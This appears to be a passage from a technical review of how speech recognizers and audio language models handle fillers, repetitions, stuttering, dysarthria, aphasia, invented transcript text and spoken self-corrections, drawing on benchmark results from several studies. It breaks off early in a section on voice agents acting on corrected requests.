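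The released Whisper shows signs of the same conflict. Wagner and colleagues had it produce ten candidate transcripts of each recording and compared the two that differed most. These typically differed in about 15% of their characters for disfluent speech from meetings and were identical for audiobooks. Meetings are also harder to transcribe for other reasons, so competing styles can't explain the whole gap. But when the team trained a version that received an explicit instruction to transcribe verbatim, the figure for the same meetings fell to 8%, which suggests that style explains a good part of the gap.

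### How the next word overtakes the filler

The decoder writes one token at a time, so after "book the", it has to choose between "um" and "Friday". "Um" is correct in a verbatim transcript, and "Friday" is correct in a clean one. Once the decoder writes "Friday", it continues from there and leaves out the "um".

*UMAI* (Kim, 2026) looked inside Qwen3-ASR, a recently released recognizer with 1.7 billion parameters, to study how it leaves out disfluencies. The test recordings came from AMI, a collection of meetings with verbatim transcripts. Speakers said "uh" or "um" 3,067 times, and the recognizer wrote 201 of them, or 6.6%. It wrote only 15 that nobody had said.

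The figure could be this low because the sound of the filler never reaches the decoder in usable form, or because it reaches the decoder but still doesn't produce a token. To find out which, Kim took 600 utterances from other AMI meetings and made the recognizer follow the verbatim transcript. At each of the 559 fillers in the transcript, Kim checked where the decoder ranked the filler among all possible next tokens. The filler was usually second or third, and it was in the top five 77% of the time. The top-ranked token was usually the word that came after the filler.

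Kim then traced how this ranking developed. The decoder has 28 layers, and each one adjusts a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. Normally only the list from the last layer goes to the output step, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies the output step to the lists from earlier layers too, to show which tokens would rank highest if processing stopped there. These are the results for the 490 fillers that had a word after them:

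| Decoder layer | Median rank of the filler | Median rank of the next word | Places where the filler ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 194 | 3,767 | 81% |
| 18 | 69 | 675 | 71% |
| 19 | 11 | 65 | 65% |
| 20 to 23 | about 20 | from 9 to 1 | from 45% down to 19% |
| 28 (last) | 3 | 1 | 29% |

In the first 16 layers, the filler and the next word both ranked in the hundreds or thousands, so their order means little. The filler then rose faster and ranked higher in most places through layer 19. From layer 20 on, the next word usually ranked higher.

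The 29% in the last row is much higher than the 6.6% of fillers that the recognizer wrote on its own, partly because a filler can outrank the next word and still rank below a third token. The forced transcripts also contained earlier fillers, which probably made further ones more likely. Kim's measurements show where in the network the next word starts to outrank the filler, but not why. The most likely reason is the training data, since a decoder trained on clean transcripts has learned to skip the filler and predict the next word.

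### Reading the missing fillers from the internal states

If the information is still in the middle layers, a program might recover it without changing the recognizer. Kim's method, UMAI ("UM Aware Inference"), lets the recognizer transcribe a recording as usual and saves its internal states along the way. It then examines every gap between words in the finished transcript.

For the gap between "the" and "Friday", UMAI takes the states of all 28 decoder layers at the step that produced the beginning of "Friday" and at the next step. It also finds the stretch of the recording that belongs to the gap, using the decoder's attention weights, which show how heavily each step drew on each moment of sound. A small statistical model then estimates how likely each moment in that stretch is to be silence, an ordinary word, a filler, a cut-off word or a repetition.

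UMAI combines these measurements using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums that best separate labeled groups. The main groups are gaps with a missing filler, gaps where some other word is missing, gaps beside a misrecognized word, and gaps where nothing is missing. Kim calculated the weights from 66,900 utterances in AMI's training meetings. For each gap, UMAI calculates the probability that a filler is missing and inserts an "uh" or "um" tag if that probability exceeds 0.75. It never changes the existing words, so deleting the tags restores the original transcript.

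Kim scored the result with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of written fillers that are correct) and recall (the share of spoken fillers that were written):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of fillers written correctly, FP the number written where nobody said one, and FN the number missed. On the AMI test meetings, the figures were:

| System | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
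|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 201 | 15 | 2,866 | 93.1% | 6.6% | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR with UMAI | 2,270 | 162 | 797 | 93.3% | 74.0% | 82.6 |

The recognizer's precision was already high, but F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system that misses most fillers scores badly. UMAI raised recall more than tenfold without reducing precision, and increased processing time by 14%.

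The scores depend somewhat on what counts as a filler. Kim counted only "uh" and "um". A broader rule that also counts sounds such as "hm" and "ah" gives 16.5 for the recognizer alone and 78.1 with UMAI. Kim adopted part of the narrower rule after looking at errors on the test meetings, so there is reason to distrust the exact figure, but the improvement is large under either rule.

UMAI did even better on nyra labs' Nyra Verbatim Speech Benchmark, where F1 rose from 37.2 to 96.5. The English part has 4,957 utterances, all read aloud by one speaker from transcripts of conversations. Fillers read by one person in a studio are probably easier to detect than those in a meeting. Kim also chose the 0.75 threshold using this benchmark, so the AMI figure is the better guide to ordinary speech.

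In a sample of UMAI's errors, 13 of the 17 clear false insertions were an "uh" next to "a" or "the", which is understandable because a drawn-out "a" can sound exactly like "uh". The most common real miss in the sample was a single filler that UMAI left untagged. In other cases, the recognizer had already written the filler as another word, which UMAI can't replace, or the speaker said two or three fillers in a row and UMAI inserted only one tag.

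The same approach failed for cut-off words and repetitions. When a speaker breaks off after "prob-", the recognizer's first token is already the start of "probably", so there is no gap to fill. When a speaker repeats a word, the sound raises the second copy from rank 13 to rank 2, but from layer 22 on, the word after the repetition ranks first. Kim checked about 24,000 places where a repetition might be missing. One was actually missing in only 511 of them, and the method could identify at most 3 of those without also inserting a false repetition. Part of the difficulty is probably that the second "the" in "the the" sounds like any other "the", while "uh" has a distinctive sound.

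### Scoring rules that delete the evidence

The usual tests give developers little reason to fix the problem. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known public comparison of recognizers, which *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes. Before calculating WER, a program normalizes both the recognizer's output and the reference transcript by removing punctuation and capitalization, turning "zero" into "0", standardizing spelling and deleting filler words. These steps closely follow the normalizer that OpenAI uses for Whisper. A news report in The Decoder, *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*, gives "uh" and "mhm" as examples of deleted words.

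Srivastav and colleagues ignore "um" in scoring for the sake of fairness, because some recognizers remove disfluencies on purpose and the test sets follow different transcription rules. As a result, a recognizer that omits every "um" scores the same as one that writes them all, and an improvement as large as UMAI's would not move a system up the leaderboard.

The normalizer doesn't remove repetitions, so a recognizer still loses points for omitting repetitions that the reference includes or writing ones that the reference leaves out. Four of the eight test sets in the leaderboard's main English ranking keep at least some disfluencies in their references and the other four don't, so no consistent policy matches all eight.

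Wagner and colleagues estimated the effect of transcription style on word error rate (WER) by scoring verbatim and clean references for the same recordings against each other, as if one were a recognizer's output. The two differed by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM and 12.1% on AMI, although both contained every word of the speaker's message. Whisper's WER on TED-LIUM was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending only on which reference was used.

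On AMI, they attribute about 60% of Whisper's reported errors to style. They counted the words of the clean reference that were missing from the output and treated all other errors as differences of style. Those other errors include any words Whisper made up, so 60% is more likely too high than too low. Even a somewhat lower figure would mean that much of the published error rate for meetings reflects transcription rules rather than misheard words.

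No experiment has tested how much these scores influence developers, so their influence can only be inferred. The evidence for the effect of training transcripts is stronger, and most remedies start with those transcripts.

### Fine-tuning on verbatim transcripts

In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) fine-tuned a large version of Whisper to transcribe exactly what people said. Their data included about 29,000 clips from AMI and about 105,000 short podcast clips, each cut to contain an "uh" or "um" with a few seconds of speech on either side. They also used recordings of people reading sentences aloud, but excluded any whose transcript differed noticeably from Whisper's output, because such transcripts were less likely to be verbatim. They reassigned two of the model's existing tokens to "uh" and "um" so that it would always spell them the same way.

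WER on the AMI test meetings fell from 16.8% to 9.7%, and on TED-LIUM from 4.0% to 3.3%. Accuracy on audiobooks hardly changed. On AMI, omitted words fell by more than WER did, from 11.8 to 2.3 per hundred, so other errors must have risen, from about 5 to 7.5 per hundred, perhaps because a model that attempts mumbled fragments gets some of them wrong.

The model that the company later released is more accurate still. Its accompanying page, nyra labs' *CrisperWhisper*, reports a WER of 8.7% on AMI, compared with 16.0% for Whisper large-v3. The Open ASR Leaderboard ignores fillers and gives the same 8.7%, so the advantage must come from other things, such as how the model handles repetitions and cut-off words, and its training on other AMI meetings. On Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls, the model did slightly worse than Whisper (12.4%, compared with 11.3%).

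The page also shows the two models' transcripts side by side. Where Whisper wrote "influence our natural surrounding", CrisperWhisper wrote "our" three times, with an "um" after the first and an "uh" after the second.

### Precise labels for hesitations

Training on verbatim transcripts can help even when nobody wants the fillers in the output. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on recordings of people learning English. Human transcribers had marked each hesitation with a general tag that didn't specify the sound. Lin and colleagues compared three versions of the transcripts: one without hesitations, one with "#" for every hesitation, and one in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had used the audio to replace each "#" with a likely "um" or "uh". Running Gemini on the whole collection cost $5.

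| Hesitations in the training transcripts | WER | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| "#" for each hesitation | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| "um" or "uh" | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The scoring program removed all hesitations before scoring, so these differences come only from the other words. Lin and colleagues suggest that a precise label helps the model match sounds to text, while "#" stands for several different sounds. A model that has a token for "um" may also be less likely to mistake the sound for part of a neighboring word.

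The comparison between "#" and the real fillers is easier to interpret because only the labels differ. The version without hesitations also lacked punctuation, which may account for some of the gap between 6.2% and 5.5%. The experiment covers only one model and one group of speakers, but it gives developers a reason to keep fillers in their training data even if their customers want clean text.

### Prompting, and the words it invents

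Fine-tuning needs data and computing time. An option that needs less of both is to give Whisper a short text before the recording. The model treats this text as if it were earlier speech. If the text contains "um", the model is more likely to write "um".

McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tried this on recordings of 22 people describing a picture story. Without a prompt, Whisper large-v3 wrote 2.5% as many fillers as the speakers said. With the best prompt, it wrote 41% as many. These figures compare total counts without checking that the written fillers match the spoken ones, so the true recall may be lower.

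Prompting also made Whisper output words the speaker never said. With the prompt "um, uh", one transcript contained "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase". With "include filler words um uh", another ended with "i hope you enjoyed it and i'll see you in the next one", like an online video. Whisper was trained on recordings from the web, which probably explains that ending. It can also output unspoken words without a prompt, especially for speakers with language impairments.

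The prompt that worked best was "man woman suitcase city um uh", which contains words from the story. McGuire found it by trial and error on the same recordings used for the final scores, so it might not work as well on new ones. Someone transcribing unfamiliar recordings wouldn't know which words to include.

McGuire also tested four commercial services after turning on their settings for keeping disfluencies. The speakers used 157 fillers and repeated themselves 40 times. AssemblyAI transcribed 155 fillers but only 9 repetitions, while RevAI transcribed 152 fillers and 32 repetitions. A setting for keeping disfluencies may therefore apply mainly to fillers, so a customer who needs repetitions has to test for them separately.

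### A switch for transcription style

Users differ in whether they want verbatim or clean transcripts, so some developers train one model to write both. The transcription company Rev trained its Reverb model on 120,000 hours of speech with verbatim transcripts and 80,000 hours with lightly edited ones (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Reverb*). Extra weights in the first and last blocks of the encoder and decoder control the style, which the user sets with a number between 0 (clean) and 1 (verbatim).

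In one example, the verbatim setting produced "it's it's a it's a long list", while the clean and halfway settings both produced "it's a long list". But the halfway setting kept an earlier repetition, "if you if you", that the clean setting removed. The user can't choose which disfluencies an intermediate setting keeps.

Wagner and colleagues' 2026 model has a similar switch with only two settings, verbatim and clean, which are selected by special tokens called mode tags at the start of the decoder's input. During training, the same recording appeared sometimes with "verbatim" tags and a verbatim transcript, and sometimes with "clean" tags and a clean one, so the model could learn that the choice depended on the tags, not the sound. With tags, F1 for disfluencies stayed near 80% whatever the mix of training data. Without tags, it was 2% when only 10% of the transcripts were verbatim.

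They also froze every existing weight in Whisper and trained only the embeddings of 27 new tokens, including the mode tags and the tokens for "uh" and "um". F1 rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German, even though all of the verbatim training data was English. New embeddings alone can't teach a network to detect sounds it has never distinguished, so Whisper must already have been representing many of the disfluencies. This agrees with Kim's findings in a different recognizer. The German figure is less certain because it comes from 202 utterances that the researchers recorded themselves.

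The comparison of several systems uses the same read-aloud recordings as the English part of the Nyra benchmark. The scores are F1 percentages, and the first column also includes sounds such as laughter.

| System | All events | Fillers | Repetitions | Cut-off words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (medium version) | 12.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| CrisperWhisper | 73.2 | 81.7 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 85.8 | 92.5 | 84.8 | 17.0 |
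| Reverb | 86.3 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| Mode tags, with the decoder retrained | 90.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 43.2 |

CrisperWhisper scored zero on cut-off words mostly because of spelling. The scoring program requires a hyphen after the fragment, and sample transcripts from nyra labs show that CrisperWhisper leaves it out. When any token in the right place counted, CrisperWhisper found 73% of cut-off words and the model with mode tags found 95%. The team that ran this comparison also made two of the five systems and the scoring rules, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. But the results agree with Kim's on which disfluencies are harder. Verbatim systems handle fillers and repetitions well, while cut-off words remain difficult, at least to write in a consistent form.

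The switch can improve both kinds of transcript. With the tags set to "clean", the retrained model had a word error rate of 9.4% against clean references. The original Whisper, which left in some disfluencies, had a rate of 14.2%.

Because verbatim training data is still scarce, Wagner and colleagues also trained their model on a task they call "verbatimize". The model receives a recording and a clean transcript, copies the transcript and inserts the disfluencies it detects in the audio. On meeting recordings with many technical terms and names, it preserved 96% of the rare words, compared with 7% when it had only the audio. Companies with large archives of clean transcripts could use this method to make them verbatim if they have kept the recordings.

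### When to clean a transcript and when to keep every word

Clean transcripts are easier to read, and most people who dictate a message want only the message. Captions also have to fit on a screen. Bhandari and colleagues say, without giving figures, that caption readers prefer Reverb's halfway setting, which removes some hesitations and stutters but keeps all the content.

Clinicians often need the words that a clean transcript leaves out. They count disfluencies and measure how long they last to plan treatment for people who stutter, and the rate of disfluencies can also give information about a patient's thinking. The *CrisperWhisper* paper cites earlier work by the same group that used only the timing of speech to distinguish four types of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, with an F1 of 81.6. Such measurements are unreliable if the recognizer omits an "um" and records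 the time as silence.

Errors in the transcript carry over to any program that uses it. Romana and colleagues trained a language model to find disfluencies in transcripts. Its recall for cut-off words fell from 0.88 on human transcripts to 0.28 on transcripts from Whisper, even though they had fine-tuned Whisper to write verbatim. Some of the drop came from inaccurate timestamps, because they scored the model on each short stretch of audio.

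In language testing, a clean transcript can make a learner seem more fluent than they are. One of McGuire's speakers said two people were "carrying the same carrier i think i mean the suitcase". Without a prompt, Whisper wrote "carrying the same suitcase i think". It also changed "there is the uh stars" to "there are stars", which corrects the learner's grammar. Both edits improve the text for a general reader, but a teacher or examiner would assess sentences the learner never said.

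Lin and colleagues also list legal proceedings and medical consultations among the uses that call for verbatim transcripts. *VAANI*'s instructions include the example "I was in my office, no sorry, home". If a witness said this, a clean transcript would give only "home", and a lawyer reading it would not know that the witness had first said "office".

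## Repetition, stuttering and speech that is broken up throughout

Saying "um" or repeating a whole word leaves the surrounding words intact, but repeating part of a word, as in "ca-ca-capital", changes the sounds from which a recognizer has to identify that word. It has to treat "ca", "ca" and "capital" as three attempts at one word, although each "ca" could also be the start of "cat" or "cabin". If it gets this wrong, it may output real words that the speaker never said. In an example from *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), a person who stutters said "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff", and a recent recognizer transcribed it as "just kind of your bureaucratic self". A program that cleans up transcripts is unlikely to delete "your", because it is an ordinary word.

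Repeated sounds are a common feature of stuttering. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) also lists prolongations, where the speaker involuntarily holds a sound, and blocks, where the speaker temporarily can't start or continue one.

### Fillers, pauses and repetitions compared

The most detailed test of how disfluencies affect audio language models comes from Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*. They took 2,300 general knowledge questions and had a speech synthesizer read each one fluently, then again with each of nine kinds of disruption. Six affect what the speaker says or how, and three add noise, music or other voices. They gave the recordings to 22 models and scored each model relative to its own fluent performance:

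$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy on disrupted questions}}{\text{accuracy on fluent questions}}$$

OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio, for example, answered 62% of the questions correctly when the speech was fluent. Its repetition score of 0.94 means it answered about 58% correctly when the speech contained repetitions.

On average, the models scored 0.76 with repetitions, 0.89 with fillers and 0.90 with silent pauses. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the software inserted repetitions much more densely than fillers. One question became "Which A-african cou-country has the lar-largest p-population?", with four of its seven words broken.

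The models scored 0.95 when the software repeated whole words, 0.72 when it repeated the beginnings of words and 0.65 when it repeated any part of a word. All three versions used the same settings for how often to repeat, so most of the harm must come from breaking up the words and not from the extra material. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered the question about Africa with "South Africa" instead of "Nigeria", and its answer contained part of the stutter in the phrase "African co - countries".

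Liu and colleagues also varied the severity. At the severe level, the software repeated a sound up to four times and inserted pauses of up to 0.9 seconds, compared with two times and 0.5 seconds at the mild level. The first column of the table averages the scores of the 19 audio language models they tested at every level. The other two columns are cascades, in which GPT-4o answers from a recognizer's transcript. Each cell gives the relative score for mild and then severe disfluency.

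| Disfluency | Audio language models | Whisper + GPT-4o | wav2vec 2.0 + GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words repeated | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.01, 1.00 |
| Beginnings of words repeated | 0.86, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.71 | 0.94, 0.81 |
| Fillers | 0.95, 0.81 | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.92 |
| Silent pauses | 0.94, 0.81 | 0.99, 0.88 | 0.89, 0.66 |

The wav2vec 2.0 cascade handled broken words better than the Whisper cascade, although wav2vec 2.0 is generally the less accurate recognizer. This is probably because wav2vec 2.0 spells out the sounds it detects without predicting each word from the preceding text. It may therefore write a stutter as a meaningless fragment, which GPT-4o can recognize as a stutter and ignore. Whisper's decoder is more likely to turn the fragment into a real word.

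Across all nine kinds of disruption, the Whisper cascade averaged 0.95 and the audio language models 0.82. Liu and colleagues conclude that audio language models lag behind cascades, but much of the gap comes from a condition they call "restart", in which half a minute or more of irrelevant talk comes before the question. The cascade scored 0.99 there and the audio models averaged 0.48, which is weak evidence about stuttering. The cascade also had the advantage of using GPT-4o, a much stronger language model than most of the audio models contain.

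The fairest comparison for repetition is between GPT-4o-audio, which scored 0.94, and the Whisper cascade, which scored 0.83. Kimi-Audio, a freely available audio model, also beat the cascade on repetition (0.87) and on the overall average (0.98). Many smaller audio language models handle broken words worse than the cascade, but these results show that the weakness doesn't extend to the whole class.

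### What synthetic stuttering leaves out

A synthesizer can produce the same question with and without a stutter, so any change in a model's accuracy must come from the stutter. The questions also remained understandable. Listeners who heard a tenth of the recordings with repetitions gave them 0.97 out of 1 for clarity of meaning.

But these listeners didn't judge whether the recordings sounded like people who stutter. The software placed repetitions at random and produced forms such as "is-s" and "America-a", whereas stuttering mostly affects the beginnings of words. Liu and colleagues mention Parkinson's disease and stroke as reasons for the benchmark, but it contains no recordings of people with either condition. They acknowledge that it leaves out disorders of articulation.

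Real stuttering is also harder to divide into types. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), people who stutter helped write rules for labeling recordings and found that the types often overlap. One annotator described a sound as a "prolongation infused with repetition". *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that some speakers avoid a block by switching to another word and others pause on purpose. A recording can therefore sound fluent even when the speaker is working hard to avoid stuttering.

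Synthetic data has the same limitation when developers use it for training. In *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026), fine-tuning Whisper on synthetic stuttering reduced its errors on synthetic stuttering. Testing whether it would help Indonesians who stutter requires recordings of their speech.

### Recordings of people who stutter

Toyin and colleagues tested 11 recognizers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. They scored each transcript against both a clean and a verbatim reference, and the choice changed which recognizer came first:

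| Recognizer | WER, clean reference | WER, verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Unlike Canary and Whisper, the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model relies mainly on the sound at each moment, as wav2vec 2.0 does, so it follows a stutter more closely.

The results by type of stutter support the explanation that stuttering causes errors by changing the sequence of sounds. Prolongations caused the fewest errors, probably because a stretched sound keeps its place in the word. Repetitions of part of a syllable or of several syllables together caused the most. When one speaker said "i had the th the th th therapy", Canary transcribed it as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", which loses the key word, "therapy". The CTC model's output ended in "they they a rapi", which preserves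 some of that word's sound.

Few studies have tested whether audio language models understand real stuttering. *Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (Okocha, Grant and Liu, 2026) used interviews in which children who stutter talked with an adult. The models had to decide whether a written statement followed from what the child said, contradicted it or did neither. A cascade of Whisper and the language model Qwen 2.5 got 74% right. The best audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which contains a language model from the same family, got 68%. The difference is only 12 of 207 judgments, so it is weak evidence that the cascade is better. Five of the eight audio models scored between 28% and 41%, near the 33% expected from guessing, and they rarely or never recognized a contradiction.

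Okocha and colleagues say accuracy falls significantly as disfluency increases, but their figures don't show a steady decline. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 54% for the least disfluent quarter of the interviews, 66% for the third quarter and 53% for the most disfluent. With only six or seven interviews in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The adult's voice in the recordings may also have caused some of the errors.

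### Dysarthria and aphasia

Some conditions affect almost every word. Dysarthria is a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech, which can make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. Causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. These are the word error rates for four of the services:

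| Severity | AssemblyAI | Whisper large-v3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (2 speakers) | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Moderate (2 speakers) | 18.2% | 17.7% | 17.9% | 22.5% |
| Severe (4 speakers) | 51.8% | 52.9% | 60.1% | 65.7% |

People with mild dysarthria could expect about the same accuracy as anyone else, while people with severe dysarthria would have about half their words transcribed wrong. For severe dysarthria, GPT-4o and Gemini did no better than the recognizers, although audio language models might in principle use context to guess unclear words. Some of GPT-4o's errors came from switching into other languages. Telling it to transcribe the English speech verbatim reduced its error rate to about 53%, level with Whisper's. The sample is too small to predict accuracy for any individual, and results might differ for people with Parkinson's disease.

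Training on impaired speech helps a great deal. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that gave research teams over 400 hours of recordings from more than 500 people with various speech disabilities. The winning system had a WER of 8.11%. The speakers differ from those in Alsayegh and Masood's study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

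A recognizer can also learn one person's speech. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Whisper on recordings of one German speaker with dysarthria brought its WER below 10%. But the person has to record training material first, which can be tiring for someone who has difficulty speaking.

Aphasia, the language disorder described earlier, often produces long pauses, fragments and abandoned phrases. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. The services had error rates of 12% to 17% for people with aphasia and 6% to 9% for the others. The average rate ranged from 12% for anomic aphasia, the mildest type, to 31% for global aphasia, the most severe. The transcripts date from October 2023,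 so current services may do better.

Mei and colleagues had to replace Microsoft's default recognizer with another version because the default stopped transcribing during long pauses. If someone with aphasia pauses for long, the rest of their sentence could be missing from the transcript. Voice agents that treat a silence as the end of a turn can cut people off in a similar way.

The researchers also asked six people with aphasia which style of transcript they preferred. All six chose the cleanest style, which left out fillers, fragments and repeated phrases, because it best reflected what they meant to say. Some thought a less edited version could help track their progress in therapy.

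### Text that nobody said

Long pauses can also lead a recognizer to invent text. The best-known study of this problem is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice. Invented text often changed between runs, so they looked for transcripts that differed and contained extra words, then checked them by hand. They found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%). The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed inventions that were the same in both runs.

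When one person retelling a fairy tale trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" In another transcript, it added that a boy with an umbrella had "killed a number of people". Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% of the invented passages as harmful because they contained violence, false personal details, or language that made the speaker sound like a broadcaster or directed readers to a website.

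Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Silence or very faint speech filled 41% of the average recording in the aphasia group, compared with 15% in the other group. Recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to have invented text, even after the researchers accounted for aphasia, age and other factors. During a silence, the decoder has little sound to work from, so it may continue the text with a phrase that was common in its training data.

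OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and when Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from people with aphasia. Meanwhile, companies had begun using Whisper in medicine. Mei and colleagues cite a press investigation that found that Nabla, a medical transcription tool that uses Whisper, had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits.

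*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that Whisper still writes sentences when a recording contains no speech. It also notes that newer models such as Distil-Whisper learned from Whisper's transcripts, so they can inherit the fault. How often this happens depends heavily on the sounds in the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40% of recordings without speech. On other collections of noise and everyday sounds, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) measured rates of 87% for large-v3 and 73% for the small version, so a larger model doesn't necessarily hallucinate less.

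In 2023 and early 2024, neither Koenecke and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues found invented text in services competing with OpenAI's, and Koenecke's group considered it a problem specific to OpenAI. Later tests contradict this. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of recognizer output in which people marked invented text, found it in 21% to 44% of utterances for every recognizer tested. Those rates apply to its own recordings and would be far too high as estimates for ordinary speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR wrote text for 25% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model, which learns to judge how uncertain the signal is.

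Some newer recognizers invent fewer words when part of the speech is missing. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the speech in a set of recordings and counted the words each recognizer inserted. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365 and Qwen3-ASR inserted 1,353. Over a third of Whisper's insertions were phrases repeated in a loop, compared with 3% of Qwen3-ASR's. Granite, another recent recognizer, also produced many loops. The paper attributes them to how strongly Granite compresses the audio before decoding.

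Training on verbatim transcripts may also help. Wagner and colleagues ran CrisperWhisper on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified. It produced no harmful hallucinations, but it got stuck in loops on 10 of the recordings. Wagner and colleagues removed the loops by deleting every word timestamped as shorter than 50 milliseconds, which is too short for a spoken word.

These newer tests use noise files or masked recordings rather than long pauses by people with aphasia, so they don't measure how often current recognizers invent text when transcribing the people in the 2024 study.

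### Asking the speaker to repeat a word

A person who misses an important word can say "Pardon?" In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio language models do anything similar. They used two sets of 1,000 recordings, each with a written question about what the speakers said. In one recording, someone says "I like steak the most", and the question asks for that person's favorite food. The researchers covered "steak" with noise, so that even a human listener couldn't answer. As a control, they covered a less important word, so the question could still be answered.

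For the unanswerable questions, a model scored 1 if it identified the missing information and asked for it, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else, including a guess. GPT-4o sorted the responses into these categories. The table shows each model's average score as a percentage, next to the share of answerable questions it got right.

| Model | Short conversations: correct answers | Short conversations: repair score | Longer recordings: correct answers | Longer recordings: repair score |
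|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8% | 14.2% | 39.5% | 27.7% |

Qwen2.5-Omni correctly answered more than three quarters of the answerable questions in the short conversations, but almost always guessed when the answer was missing. The repair scores also overstate how often models asked for a repeat. GPT-4o's score of 25.4% could mean that it asked about a quarter of the time, or that it never asked and gave a general refusal about half the time.

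Huang and colleagues combined the two abilities with a harmonic mean, the same kind of average as F1. If *C* is the share of correct answers and *R* is the repair score, then

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{2CR}{C + R}$$

On this measure, Gemini scores 77.2 for the short conversations and Qwen2.5-Omni scores 2.0. A model can't score high by answering some questions well and guessing the rest, or by refusing to answer any.

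Unlike a voice agent in conversation, the models in this test were answering written questions about other people's recorded conversations, and their instructions told them to answer. Both conditions may have made them less likely to ask for a repeat. An agent talking directly to the person who said the unclear word might ask more often. The models are also from 2024 and 2025.

Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering made little difference overall. Covering a longer stretch of sound around the missing word helped most of them, apparently because the gap was more obvious. A stuttered word may be harder to notice than either kind of gap, because the recording still contains speech at that point and the model can mistake it for a different word.

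## Self-corrections: why systems act on words the speaker has taken back

A caller who says "book me a flight to New York, actually, wait, make that Boston" wants to fly to Boston. Both city names are clearly audible, so asking the caller to repeat a word would not help. Only the order of the names and the phrase between them show that the caller has replaced "New York" (the reparandum) with "Boston" (the repair).

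Someone reading a transcript can make sense of both cities, but a voice agent has to choose one because it acts through tool calls. In a tool call, the language model writes the name of a function and a value for each of its arguments, and other software carries out the request. In `search_flights(destination="Boston", date="June 3")`, for example, the destination argument holds a single city.

### Where the correction gets lost

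A cascade first has to decide that the caller has finished, and then transcribes the request. A recognizer trained on clean transcripts is likely to drop words such as "actually, wait", which signal a correction. Without them, "Book me a flight to New York Boston" could mean that Boston replaces New York, that the caller wants to visit both cities, or that the trip runs from one to the other.

Even if the transcript is complete, the language model can still fill in the old city. A single short correction should be easy for a current model. But a caller may change a date, a name and an address in one conversation, and the model then has to use the latest version of each.

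Timing can cause the same mistake even when every component processes the words correctly. If the caller pauses after "New York", the cascade may treat the pause as the end of the turn and send off "book me a flight to New York", which is a complete and valid request. "Actually, wait, make that Boston" then arrives as a separate message, perhaps after the search has begun.

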